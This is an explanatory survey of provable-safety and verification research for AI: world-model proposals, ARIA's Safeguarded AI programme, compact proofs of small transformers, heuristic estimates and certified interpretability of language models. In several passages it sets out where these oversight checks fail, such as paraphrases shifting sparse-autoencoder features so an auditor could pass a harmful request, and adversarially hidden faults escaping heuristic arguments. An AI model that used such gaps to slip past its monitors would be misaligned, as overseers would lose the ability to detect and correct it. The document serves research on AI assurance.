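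Nobody knows the biological rules such a model would need. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that building a machine that could prove the DNA it makes is safe for humans would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of a single cell with unusually few genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and some viruses take years to cause harm.

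Complete rules would still need data. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect theory of physics could not show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure.

Society is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could substitute something easier to measure, but a system that searches hard for high-scoring answers may find harmful ones that the measure misses. They could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. To check that, they would still need interpretability, because they would need a reliable way to read the network's beliefs.

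*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that a proof of safety might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". This worry is minor by comparison, because current physical theories are extremely accurate under the conditions in which computers and people exist.

### How supporters reply

Supporters answer that a world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as it never rules out something that could. The seL4 proof models user programs this way, and SLAM did the same with drivers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest also modelling people this way, with a range of possible behaviours, and requiring the system to be safe for all of them.

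A cautious check on the laboratory's DNA might compare every protein the sequence encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells. If none of the encoded proteins could help a virus enter a cell, the sequence cannot make a virus that infects people. The check would reject some useful gene therapies, much as Astrée raised false alarms about correct aircraft software, and it would still miss poisons and viruses that attack crops. For a chatbot, this kind of caution quickly becomes useless, because hardly any answer is provably safe if readers might do anything with it.

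Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably. They reason that a world predictable enough for such plans should also be possible to model accurately. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful one. The attacker's knowledge may also be in a network that nobody can interpret.

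Their best reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Cohn asked for the same thing after her work on VIPER. Explicit assumptions also let people calculate how much a mistake would matter. Suppose a plan has n steps, the proof shows that it is safe according to the model, and the chance that the model is wrong at any step is at most ε. Then the plan is safe in reality with a probability of at least

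(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, a plan of 100 steps is safe with a probability of at least 90%, but for 1,000 steps that lower bound falls to 37%. Nobody can prove what ε is, so people have to estimate it from experience. Experience with ordinary requests could make this estimate too low, because an AI system that searches for designs that pass the check may find exactly the designs for which the model is wrong.

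Dalrymple and colleagues would keep monitoring the system after the proof is finished. If events didn't match the model used in the proof, a simpler backup system would take over. They would also let a system run only for a limited period before someone verifies it again, so that each proof covers less time.

### Securing the machines around the AI

Both groups also have narrower aims. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials and that attackers cannot take over critical infrastructure. Dalrymple and colleagues also want chips that work only in certain places and synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

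The last of these is much easier than proving DNA safe. Suppose a biosafety board approves a list of sequences, and the machine must make nothing else. This specification covers only the machine's inputs and outputs and does not describe human bodies. Engineers could use existing methods to prove that the machine's software meets it, though they would still have to protect the physical machine from tampering.

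The board now has to judge which sequences are dangerous. The laboratory's new enzyme is not on the board's list of approved sequences, so the machine will not make it until the board has examined it. A list of banned sequences would let the enzyme through, along with any dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to ban. With either list, the proof ensures that the machine follows the board's decision, which is valuable if an AI system or a hacker might otherwise control the machine.

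Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for making capable AI systems safe. Some supporters of the second proposal now agree that it is a poor fit for chatbots. They see more promise in areas where the science is well understood, such as electricity grids.

### Is a general certificate impossible?

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that some of these difficulties will never go away. Agarwal imagines a checker that examines AI systems and declares each one aligned or not, where an aligned system is one that behaves as required over all possible inputs. A perfect checker would have three properties:

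- It is sound, so it never approves a misaligned system.
- It is complete, so it never rejects an aligned one.
- It is tractable, so its running time does not grow too fast with the size of the system.

According to Agarwal, a checker can have any two of these but not all three. The argument uses two theorems.

The first combines known results about the difficulty of checking networks. No method can be sound, complete and fast for every simple network unless P = NP, which is an open question. For systems that can carry out any computation, no method can be both sound and complete, however slow. Agarwal acknowledges that the second result does not apply to language models that read a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision.

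Maurer's 1979 reply to a similar argument is still valid here. A developer needs a proof about only one system and can design that system to make the proof easier. The developer can also do without completeness, as CompCert's developers did.

The second theorem is about evidence. Agarwal's example is a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a fixed threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between those two numbers. However many inputs a checker tries, some aligned system and some misaligned one will give the same outputs for all of them. A sound checker must then reject both, so it isn't complete.

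That is correct if the checker can only try inputs, but Agarwal's definition also allows a checker to look inside the system. A checker that reads the threshold and compares it with 0.05 is always right and finishes in one step. The second theorem therefore limits testing, but not methods that work from the text of a program or the weights of a network, such as verification and interpretability.

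Agarwal also trained a small network with two inputs and 32 neurons, and tried to prove that its output is at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. The method computes a range of possible values at each layer, as Astrée does for a program's variables. It succeeded for areas covering up to 49% of the region, but from 64% upwards the ranges were too wide to give an answer. Slower, exact methods exist for networks this small, so the experiment shows a weakness of one fast method, not a limit on all methods.

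Agarwal accepts that people can prove how a system behaves on a limited set of inputs, but warns that making sure that set covers the inputs the system will receive in use can be harder than the proof itself. The warning is sound whether or not the theorems hold.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, set out to build the second proposal. Its programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million, and Dalrymple was its first director. ARIA originally divided the work into three parts:

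1. Researchers would create a language for writing world models and specifications, and software for checking proofs.
2. A machine-learning team would use advanced AI to help experts build world models and to train systems that people could verify.
3. Other teams would show that the results worked in critical physical settings, such as energy networks.

The second part was the most ambitious. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for it. Its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) describes the goal as an alternative route to "safe and transformative AI".

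ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He said ordinary AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to pay for, and he thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen no team.

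The agency then dropped a planned second round of projects in physical settings, which were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI to the public than a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had relied on the false assumption that companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available.

Since May 2026 the programme has aimed to develop an open-source toolkit with which large numbers of AI agents can produce verified software and models, and to apply such methods to cybersecurity. Dalrymple is now an adviser, and Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, directs the programme. Before leaving the post, Dalrymple suggested a first demonstration: a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He cited DARPA's HACMS programme as evidence that verified software can resist attack.

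Most of the work ARIA has reported so far is groundwork. It funded 22 theory projects that were together supposed to produce a dissertation-length definition of the new languages. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least seven of them as closed and at least eleven as active. One applied project's team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the chains, and is now developing and testing tools with companies. ARIA was still accepting applications from teams that want to build and verify security-critical components.

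## A small transformer whose accuracy was proved by understanding it

Neither of those proposals requires proofs about a network's own weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to produce such proofs for networks small enough to understand. They trained transformers to return the largest of K numbers, which an ordinary program can do with a short loop. They then worked out how the networks find the largest number and used that explanation to prove a lower bound on the networks' accuracy.

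Most of the experiments used lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks have about 8,300 weights and a single attention head, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different places in its input. Unlike language models, they have no blocks of ordinary neurons. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random lists, which is less than 2.5% of all possible lists. On average, the trained networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of all possible lists.

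### How the networks find the largest number

The attention head gives each number in the list a score, and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 100%. The score depends almost entirely on the size of the number, and rises by about 1.24 when the number goes up by one. The shares are proportional to the exponential of the score, so each number gets e^1.24, or about 3.4, times as much attention as the number just below it. For the list 23, 27, 25, 28, the shares are roughly:

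| Number | 23 | 27 | 25 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attention | 0.2% | 22% | 2% | 76% |

The head then raises the score of each number in the list as a possible answer, in proportion to that number's share of attention, and the network returns the number with the highest total score, in this case 28. The order of the list hardly matters. The last number also has a small effect on the answer through a direct route that bypasses the attention head.

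Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, because some other answer may get a bigger boost than the number itself. Only 7⁴ = 2,401 lists consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6, so this has little effect on overall accuracy.

This explanation shows why the network works, as an invariant does for a loop. But the weights fit the explanation only approximately, whereas an invariant holds exactly, so a proof about the network has to allow for the mismatch.

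### Fewer lists to check

Each proof shows that a network's accuracy is at least some number b. It begins with a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights of any network of this design never gives a result higher than the network's true accuracy. The rest of the proof records that calculation for one network, with b as the result. This record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. A good proof strategy needs few operations and gives a value of b close to the true accuracy.

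Proofs about the network's accuracy range from showing that it is at least 0%, which takes no work, to running the network on every list, which gives the exact accuracy. For K = 4 there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists, and checking them all takes about 140 trillion operations. Adding a number to the list multiplies the number of possible lists by 64. For K = 20 there are about 10³⁶ lists, and checking them would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computing as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020.

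Knowing how the network is built and what it ignores removes most of this work. The attention head mixes contributions from the numbers in the list, so the result cannot be worse than the worst contribution alone would make it. Gross and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem, which the list 10, 20, 40, 30 roughly illustrates. Its largest number is 40 and its last is 30. Simpler lists have the same largest and last numbers and contain at most one other number from the original, such as 10, 10, 40, 30 and 20, 40, 20, 30. If the network outputs 40 for all of these simpler lists, it also outputs 40 for the original.

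The calculation therefore only has to go through combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 64³ = 262,144, each in a few versions, however long the original lists are. It counts the network as wrong on any list where it can't show that the network is right, so the bound is lower than the true accuracy.

Strategies that need less computation use more of the explanation. Numbers well below the largest get very little attention, so the calculation can group them and use a worst-case bound on their contribution, which leaves only pairs of numbers to check. It can also replace the full table of attention scores with the pattern "larger numbers score higher", plus an allowance for error.

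| Strategy for K = 4 | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs, with attention scores reduced to one pattern | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, with the cheapest allowance for error | 2 million | 31.6% |

Reducing the scores to one pattern should save work in bigger networks, but it doesn't save any at this size.

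Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: one that checked every list, one that used combinations of three, and 100 variations on pairs. They also trained 604 more networks, most of them on lists of length K = 5, 10 or 20. For these lengths, they used the strategy with combinations of three to prove average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in under two minutes. This is the method's clearest success, since nobody could check every list of 20 numbers.

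Strategies that relied on the single attention pattern tended to give better bounds when the networks fitted that pattern more closely, so a more faithful explanation made for a better proof. Gross and colleagues could not shorten the proof for the part of the network they understood least. They knew that the network copies numbers, but not how its weights produce the copying, so every strategy still had to calculate the effect of each of the 64 numbers on each of the 64 possible answers.

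These proofs also have a trusted base. They treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round their results, and Gross and colleagues left rounding errors to future work. The paper also sketches some of the general arguments behind the strategies that need less computation, without giving them in full.

### How small errors become large bounds

The bound falls from 95% to 32% mainly because the calculations that use less compute have to assume the worst about several things at once, even when those worst cases can't occur together. A program analyser that tracks only ranges has the same problem with x − x, because it treats the two x's as if they could differ. Gross and colleagues found a way to avoid some of these contradictions, which raised the average bound for pairs from 35% to 70%.

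They could not avoid the problem where the weights have no recognisable pattern. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, which are tables of weights. In the network they studied most closely, the pattern "larger numbers score higher" is about 500 times as strong as the next strongest. After they removed the strongest patterns from each matrix and accounted for them exactly, the remaining weights looked like random noise.

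An invented example shows why such noise is hard to bound. Suppose every entry in the four leftover matrices is either 0.1 or −0.1. Multiplying the matrices sums over three shared dimensions of length 32, so each entry in the product is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, each either 0.0001 or −0.0001. If the signs are unrelated, most of the terms cancel and the sum is typically about 0.02. But a proof that uses only the size of the entries must allow for every term having the same sign, which would make the sum as large as 3.3, about 180 times the typical value. Each further matrix of this size would make this ratio nearly six times larger.

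The real network behaves in much the same way. The table gives different calculations of the largest difference that the leftover weights could make between the attention scores of two numbers. For comparison, raising a number by one raises its score by about 7.

| Calculation | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four matrices and look at the result | 1.85 |
| Multiply them, then apply a standard bound to the product | 10.7 |
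| Apply the same standard bound to each matrix and multiply the bounds | 43 |
| Follow differences through the matrices row by row, without multiplying them | 97 |
| Use a cruder measure of each matrix's size and multiply the results | 2,732 |

The true figure, 1.85, is too small to make the network give more attention to 39 than to 40. With a bound of 10.7, a proof can't rule that out. With a bound of 97, it can establish which of two numbers gets more attention only if they are about 15 apart. With a bound of 2,732, it can't even rule out that 0 gets more attention than 63.

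In this network, researchers can solve the problem by multiplying the matrices. A language model has many layers with other operations between them, so its weights do not reduce to one small table that people can inspect. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't build up across layers. If so, better interpretability would not close the gap, because there would be nothing more to understand. The seL4 team did not have this problem, because programmers had written every line of the kernel for a reason.

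### What an average leaves open

A bound on accuracy guarantees only an average, and even a very high average allows rare failures. A network with the average accuracy of 99.92% gives the wrong answer for about 13,000 of the 16.8 million lists, and a bound of 95.3% allows nearly 790,000 wrong answers. The bound would have to be higher than 1 − 1/16,777,216 to rule out any wrong answers.

Average accuracy also depends on how often each input occurs. Gross and colleagues give every list equal weight, so a network could score more than 99.98% while failing on all 2,401 lists of numbers from 0 to 6, which would make it useless to anyone who needed it for small numbers.

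The proofs contain more information than the average accuracy. The calculation handles the lists in groups, and if it shows that the network is right about a group, the network is right about every list in it. Gross and colleagues point out that this lets people calculate a bound on accuracy for any other mix of lists. This is better than a test score, but an attacker would choose a list from a group for which the calculation failed.

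The method works with any formally specified measure of performance, so in principle a proof could set an upper limit on how often a language model gives a particular kind of dangerous answer. The limit would have to be extremely low to be useful, because attackers look for rare failures. It would also apply to an average over prompts, which depends on how often each prompt occurs, and nobody knows that.

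### Two more kinds of network

Later projects applied the method to networks that do contain ordinary neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours, so that 58 + 3 is 2. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the network's 512 neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons estimate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, with each neuron supplying one rectangle. If the inputs are a and b, the area for a possible answer c is proportional to

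cos(k(a + b − c))

where k is a fixed frequency. This is largest when c = a + b, so the right answer gets the highest score. The network combines the results for several frequencies.

Rectangles only approximate the area. When Yip and colleagues ran the network they studied most closely on every pair of inputs, they found errors of 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. But when they calculated from the weights, without trying every pair, they could prove only upper bounds of 48% to 70% on the errors. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and these errors partly cancel. The researchers did not know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently, so the proof had to ignore most of it. The problem that Gross and colleagues met in a chain of four matrices also appeared here, within a single layer.

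Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, came closer to escaping it. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine rearrangements of five objects. Given two rearrangements, a network must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying both in turn. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

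The proof constructs an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because this network treats all pairs alike, running it on one pair shows whether it is right on every pair and by what margin the right answer outscores the others. The proof then puts an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. For any pair where this bound is smaller than the margin, the real network must also be right.

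The method proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, and it took about a third of the time needed to check every pair. It proved nothing for roughly half the networks. The researchers found that many of these did not work as the explanation described. Some, for example, had no neurons for certain combinations the explanation required.

Other researchers had already published two different explanations of networks like these. Wu and colleagues tried to base a proof on one of them and got a lower bound of 0% on every network's accuracy. Proponents of that explanation had tested it by altering the network's internal activity and observing the effects. When Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network for which the explanation could not be true, the results still seemed to support it. The attempted proof exposed a gap in the explanation that the experiments had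 missed, much as the seL4 proof exposed bugs that testing had missed.

A failed proof is weaker evidence about an explanation than a successful one, because the explanation may be right and the bounds too crude. Still, proof may currently be more useful for grading explanations than for making AI systems safe. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity, and found compact proofs promising because they take many of the criteria into account. (Jaburi also worked on the study of rearrangements.) Gross and colleagues describe their method as a way to measure understanding and do not claim that it will work for large models.

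The success with rearrangements doesn't show that it will, either. That model has only one hidden layer, so small errors have little chance to compound, and checking all 14,400 pairs takes about two seconds anyway.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might get around the obstacle by using heuristic arguments, which don't assume the worst case. In such an argument, researchers treat quantities as unrelated unless someone has found a connection between them. In the example with entries of 0.1 and −0.1, all the terms could have the same sign, but there is no reason to expect it. Researchers would therefore estimate the typical size of the sum at about 0.02, whereas a proof has to allow for 3.3. Paul Christiano and two colleagues set out the idea in 2022, and the Alignment Research Center, which also funded the work on the largest of K numbers, has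 since developed it.

In May 2026 the centre's researchers reported a test on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate a network's average output over random inputs. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and take the mean. The new method starts with a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes that description, without ever running the network.

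For a single neuron, the calculation can be exact. If the input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative numbers with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be wrong by about 0.06. In a larger network, the activations no longer follow exact bell curves, so the method tracks their averages, spreads and correlations, adds some finer corrections and leaves out the rest.

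In networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a strict enough limit on error, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width.

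The method was particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events, which matter most for safety. In one experiment, it estimated the probability that an output would exceed a threshold, using about as much computing as 5,700 samples would take. When the event was so rare that 5,700 samples would have only about a 1% chance of including it, the method's typical error was under 30%. Sampling would usually have found none and put the probability at zero. Wu and colleagues hope that developers will eventually be able to train a model to avoid a dangerous output that has never occurred in training.

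This method avoids the obstacle by giving up the guarantee. The theorem limits the average error over many random choices of weights, so the estimate for any particular network could still be badly wrong. The method also needs an exact mathematical description of the inputs, which is possible for board games and simulated physics, but nobody has one for what people type to a chatbot.

A further difficulty is that training creates the kind of connections between weights that the method assumes are absent. Perhaps for this reason, when Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a very small network to imitate another, it worked slightly less well than ordinary training. They think that handling trained networks, or networks designed by an adversary, will probably require a record of how the weights came about. If an adversary had hidden a fault in a network, a heuristic argument could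 miss it until somebody found the connection between weights that produced it.

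## Explanations of language models that come with certificates

Researchers who use heuristic arguments give up the guarantee so that they can analyze larger networks. Others keep the guarantee but prove only that an explanation matches the model for every input in a stated set. Such a certificate doesn't show that the model is accurate or safe, but with one, people who explain the model through its features or circuits would know how far to trust their explanations.

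### Pushing a set of inputs through a network

A neural-network verifier calculates limits on the outputs a network can produce for a whole set of inputs, whereas testing runs the network on one input at a time.

A network with two neurons can compute the absolute value of a number x. Neuron A outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, neuron B does the same with −x, and the network outputs A + B. For x = −0.4, A is 0, B is 0.4 and the output is 0.4.

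Suppose the verifier has to bound the output for every x from −1 to 1. The simplest method tracks only ranges, as Astrée does for a program's variables. A and B each lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but looser than necessary, because A and B are never both 1.

A better method also tracks how each neuron depends on x. For x from −1 to 1,

A lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2

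B lies between −x/2 and −x/2 + 1/2

When the verifier adds these, x/2 and −x/2 cancel. The output therefore lies between 0 and 1, which is exactly right.

In a deep network, the allowances of 1/2 build up from layer to layer, and the limits usually end up wider than necessary. The verifier may then fail to prove a true claim, but it never proves a false one. Exact methods exist for neurons this simple, but they can be extremely slow on large networks.

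To check an explanation, researchers give the model and the explanation the same input and subtract one output from the other. The verifier treats the model, the explanation and the subtraction as a single network. Suppose someone explains the two-neuron network by saying it always outputs about 0.5. The verifier can prove that this explanation is off by at most 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1. If x can be anything from −2 to 2, the network's output can reach 2, so the explanation can be off by 1.5.

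### When a paraphrase changes the features

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied a verifier to sparse autoencoders and transcoders, the replacement networks researchers use to read a language model's features. They used five families of models with published weights, and the largest model has 2.6 billion weights. Before proving anything, they checked whether the features stay the same when somebody rewords a sentence.

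In each sentence, they picked a word with many dictionary meanings and changed the text before it. A minor change replaced one word with a synonym, a medium change replaced all the content words, and a major change used a language model to rephrase the sentence. They then compared the 20 strongest features at the chosen word before and after the change. Their score is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If 10 features are on both lists, the lists contain 30 different features in total and the score is 10/30, or 0.33.

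| Model | Replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
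| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These are averages over each model's layers. A score of 0.79 means that about 18 of the 20 features survived, and 0.13 means that about 5 did.

To compute the scores, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for each rewording and drew a box around them all. If one version gives the activations (1, 2) and another gives (3, 0), the box also contains (3, 2), which neither version produced. A search program then looked for the point in the box that changed the features most. That point may not match any real sentence. On the other hand, the search may have missed worse points, so the lowest possible overlap could be smaller than the table shows.

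This matters for the paper's main example, the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online". In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight strongest features at "culture" were about biology, including mould growth and processes in cells. At the point the search found, all four were gone, and the replacements included features for professional responsibility and mathematical operations. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to a trivial synonym swap, such as "somebody" for "someone", and warn that a safety auditor reading the features would let the request through. Their appendix shows that the search produced the new features, so the example doesn't show that anyone could fool an auditor by changing that word.

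### Certified limits on the gap

Stable features alone don't make a replacement network trustworthy, because a network that displayed the same harmless features for every input would get a perfect score. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured faithfulness. For each layer, they looked for δ, the largest difference anywhere in the box between a number in the replacement network's output and the corresponding number in the model's. The verifier proves an upper limit on δ, and the search program supplies a lower limit by finding the largest difference it can.

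The verifier can check GPT-2's replacement networks, even though they turn 768 activations into 24,576 features, because they have only one layer of neurons, with a linear calculation on either side. This lets the verifier combine most of the work into one small table of weights. Checking one sentence at one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

The proved gap for the sparse autoencoder at GPT-2's layer 1 was below 1, which is not especially small, because rewording a sentence can change the model's activations by a similar amount. The proved gap grew in later layers. The search program also found larger gaps there, so the growth isn't just a result of the verifier's conservative bounds.

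At layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the typical gap for minor changes was between 0.055 and 0.225. For major changes it was between 0.19 and 1.9, a much less precise result. For 131,037 of the 131,072 features, the verifier couldn't determine whether the feature would be on or off.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 sparse autoencoder with a penalty on the range of differences that the verifier calculates. The proved limit fell by about 90%. The autoencoder also became easier to read, with an average of 14 active features per input instead of 74.

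The gap was still large. The typical proved limit was about 50, and for a quarter of the test sentences it was above 870. In a typical box, each activation stayed within about 0.7 of the middle of its range. Retraining also raised the limit for inputs very close to the original. In boxes where activations could move by only 0.01, the typical limit was 11 for the original autoencoder and 30 for the retrained one.

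Even after retraining, the verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 strongest features. It calculates the lowest strength that a feature could have in the box, then counts how many other features could reach that strength. If there are fewer than 20, the feature is guaranteed to stay in the top 20. The count assumes that all the other features could reach their highest strengths at the same time, so more of the original 20 may stay in practice.

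Part of the instability comes from the model itself, which predicted a different next word after 21% of the minor changes. An accurate explanation should change when the computation changes, so a short list of surviving features doesn't prove that the replacement network is wrong. The instability is still a problem for an auditor who wants a steady warning sign.

The certificates are also limited because they treat each layer separately. The researchers built each layer's box from activations recorded there, because pushing the original set of inputs through all the earlier layers would have made the limits too wide. A new paraphrase could therefore produce activations outside the box at some layer, and the certificate would not apply.

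Ladner and Althoff hope to join the layers by proving that every possible output of one block of the model fits inside the box for the next. Hoare's rule for sequences joins two pieces of a program in the same way. At GPT-2's layer 6, the box is still about five times too small for this. They also point out that a faithful replacement network can be incomplete, so if it has no feature for something dangerous, nobody reading it will see the danger.

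A statistical certificate is easier to get for a larger model. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the altered model predicted web text. They used the results to calculate an upper limit on the original model's average error that holds with high probability. For Llama 3 8B, this worked at the four layers they tested from layer 20 onwards. It failed at the four they tested up to layer 16, where no amount of extra text would have helped.

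The standard was low, because a certificate counted as informative if its limit was better than guessing at random from the whole vocabulary. At layer 30, where the method worked best, the altered model's top prediction matched the original's only 67% of the time. The certificate also covers only an average, and it doesn't show whether the features' labels are accurate.

### Certificates for circuits and blocks

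Three other projects certify different kinds of explanations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) searches for circuits in small image networks. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) copies language models block by block and records how well the copies match. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) rebuilds part of a language model so that people can check it with exact arithmetic.

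| Project | What it certifies | For which inputs | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and Althoff | A replacement network's output is close to the model's at one layer | Every point in a box around a sentence's recorded activations | 2.6 billion weights |
| Hadad and colleagues | A circuit's output is close to the whole network's | Every image close enough to a few chosen images | 72 components |
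| Andric | A copied block gives nearly the same results as the original | A few recorded prompts | About 3 billion weights |
| Somani | A circuit makes the same choice as a short program | 1,280 listed prompts | GPT-2 size, after rebuilding |

Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and try to remove one component at a time. They leave a component out only if a verifier proves that the remaining circuit still gives nearly the same output for every small change to the chosen images. Finding a circuit this way took between 3 and 50 minutes, and every circuit stayed faithful under all the small changes. The usual method, which checks only a sample of images, took less than a second per circuit, but only 10% to 47% of its circuits, depending on the task, stayed faithful under all the small changes. The new method's circuits were only slightly larger.

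Their paper also contains a small example of how misleading a certified circuit can be. A network combines its components' outputs by exclusive-or, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The inputs are x and y, and five components output

y, x, x, (x xor y), (x xor y)

The two copies of x cancel, and so do the last two outputs, so the network returns y. The circuit made of the first three components can be made smaller, because removing both copies of x leaves a single component that still gives the right answer. Removing components one at a time doesn't reveal this, because removing any one of them breaks the circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that one-at-a-time removal can't miss a smaller circuit in this way if the certificate also covers every combination of values that the removed components could take.

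In the same example, one copy of x and one copy of (x xor y) also combine to give y, so the network has two faithful circuits with no component in common. A certificate for either would be valid, but it wouldn't show that blocking that circuit would stop the behaviour.

The choice of examples also affects which circuit researchers find. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run a circuit-finding method on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the decisions about components on which the runs agree. Suppose each run drops any given example with 90% probability, and a component is in the circuit in more than 95% of runs. Then, with high confidence, the component will stay in the circuit after up to five examples are added, removed or replaced. The resulting circuits were often smaller and more accurate. But a method that returned the same circuit regardless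 of the examples would also pass this test, so stability doesn't prove that a circuit is faithful to the model.

Of the certificates in the table, Andric's cover the largest models but establish the least. Each "surrogate" block has the same structure as the original and a copy of its weights, so it is no easier to understand. The certificate records how closely two implementations of the same arithmetic agree on a few prompts (ten in the main test of a model called TinyLlama). Anyone can rerun the comparison, which is useful, but it guarantees nothing about other prompts.

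Andric also proved a theorem in Lean about how errors build up. Suppose each block adds an error of at most ε and can magnify an earlier error by a factor of at most L. For three blocks, the total error is at most

ε₁L₂L₃ + ε₂L₃ + ε₃

Andric's limits on L for TinyLlama's blocks range from about 160,000 to 600,000. With a factor of 200,000, an error of 0.002 could grow to 400 after one more block and 80 million after two, but the largest error in the actual runs was about 2. Gross and colleagues had the same difficulty when they multiplied worst-case bounds in much smaller networks.

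### A circuit rebuilt for proof

Somani studied the simple task of choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation, and a similar task for brackets. Somani first planned to find circuits in a trained model the size of GPT-2. One bracket circuit was right on all the prompts used to find it but wrong on 9 of 256 new ones. In the next round, the circuit failed on 1 of 256. The only bracket circuit that passed the last test, with 512 new prompts, explained very little because it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

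Somani therefore changed the model. The work included removing a step that rescales the activations, replacing two attention heads with short programs that choose words by fixed rules, and retraining only the connections of those heads. The final quotation circuit uses one of these programs and has three connections. Somani's checks established four things about it for all 1,280 prompts:

- It chooses the same quotation mark as a short reference program.
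- Irrelevant changes to the text don't affect its choice.
- Every connection is necessary, because removing any of them changes the choice on 640 prompts.
- The choice stays the same if every final activation moves by up to 0.01.

The last of these covers infinitely many cases, but the calculation is short. The circuit scores each quotation mark by multiplying the final activations by that mark's own list of weights. If no activation moves by more than ε, the higher-scoring mark's lead shrinks by at most ε times the total difference between the two lists. For example, if the lead is 3 and the weights differ by 200 in total, the choice stays the same for any movement below 3/200, or 0.015. This limit is exact because no neurons come after the final activations. The smallest limit for any of the 1,280 prompts was about 0.015.

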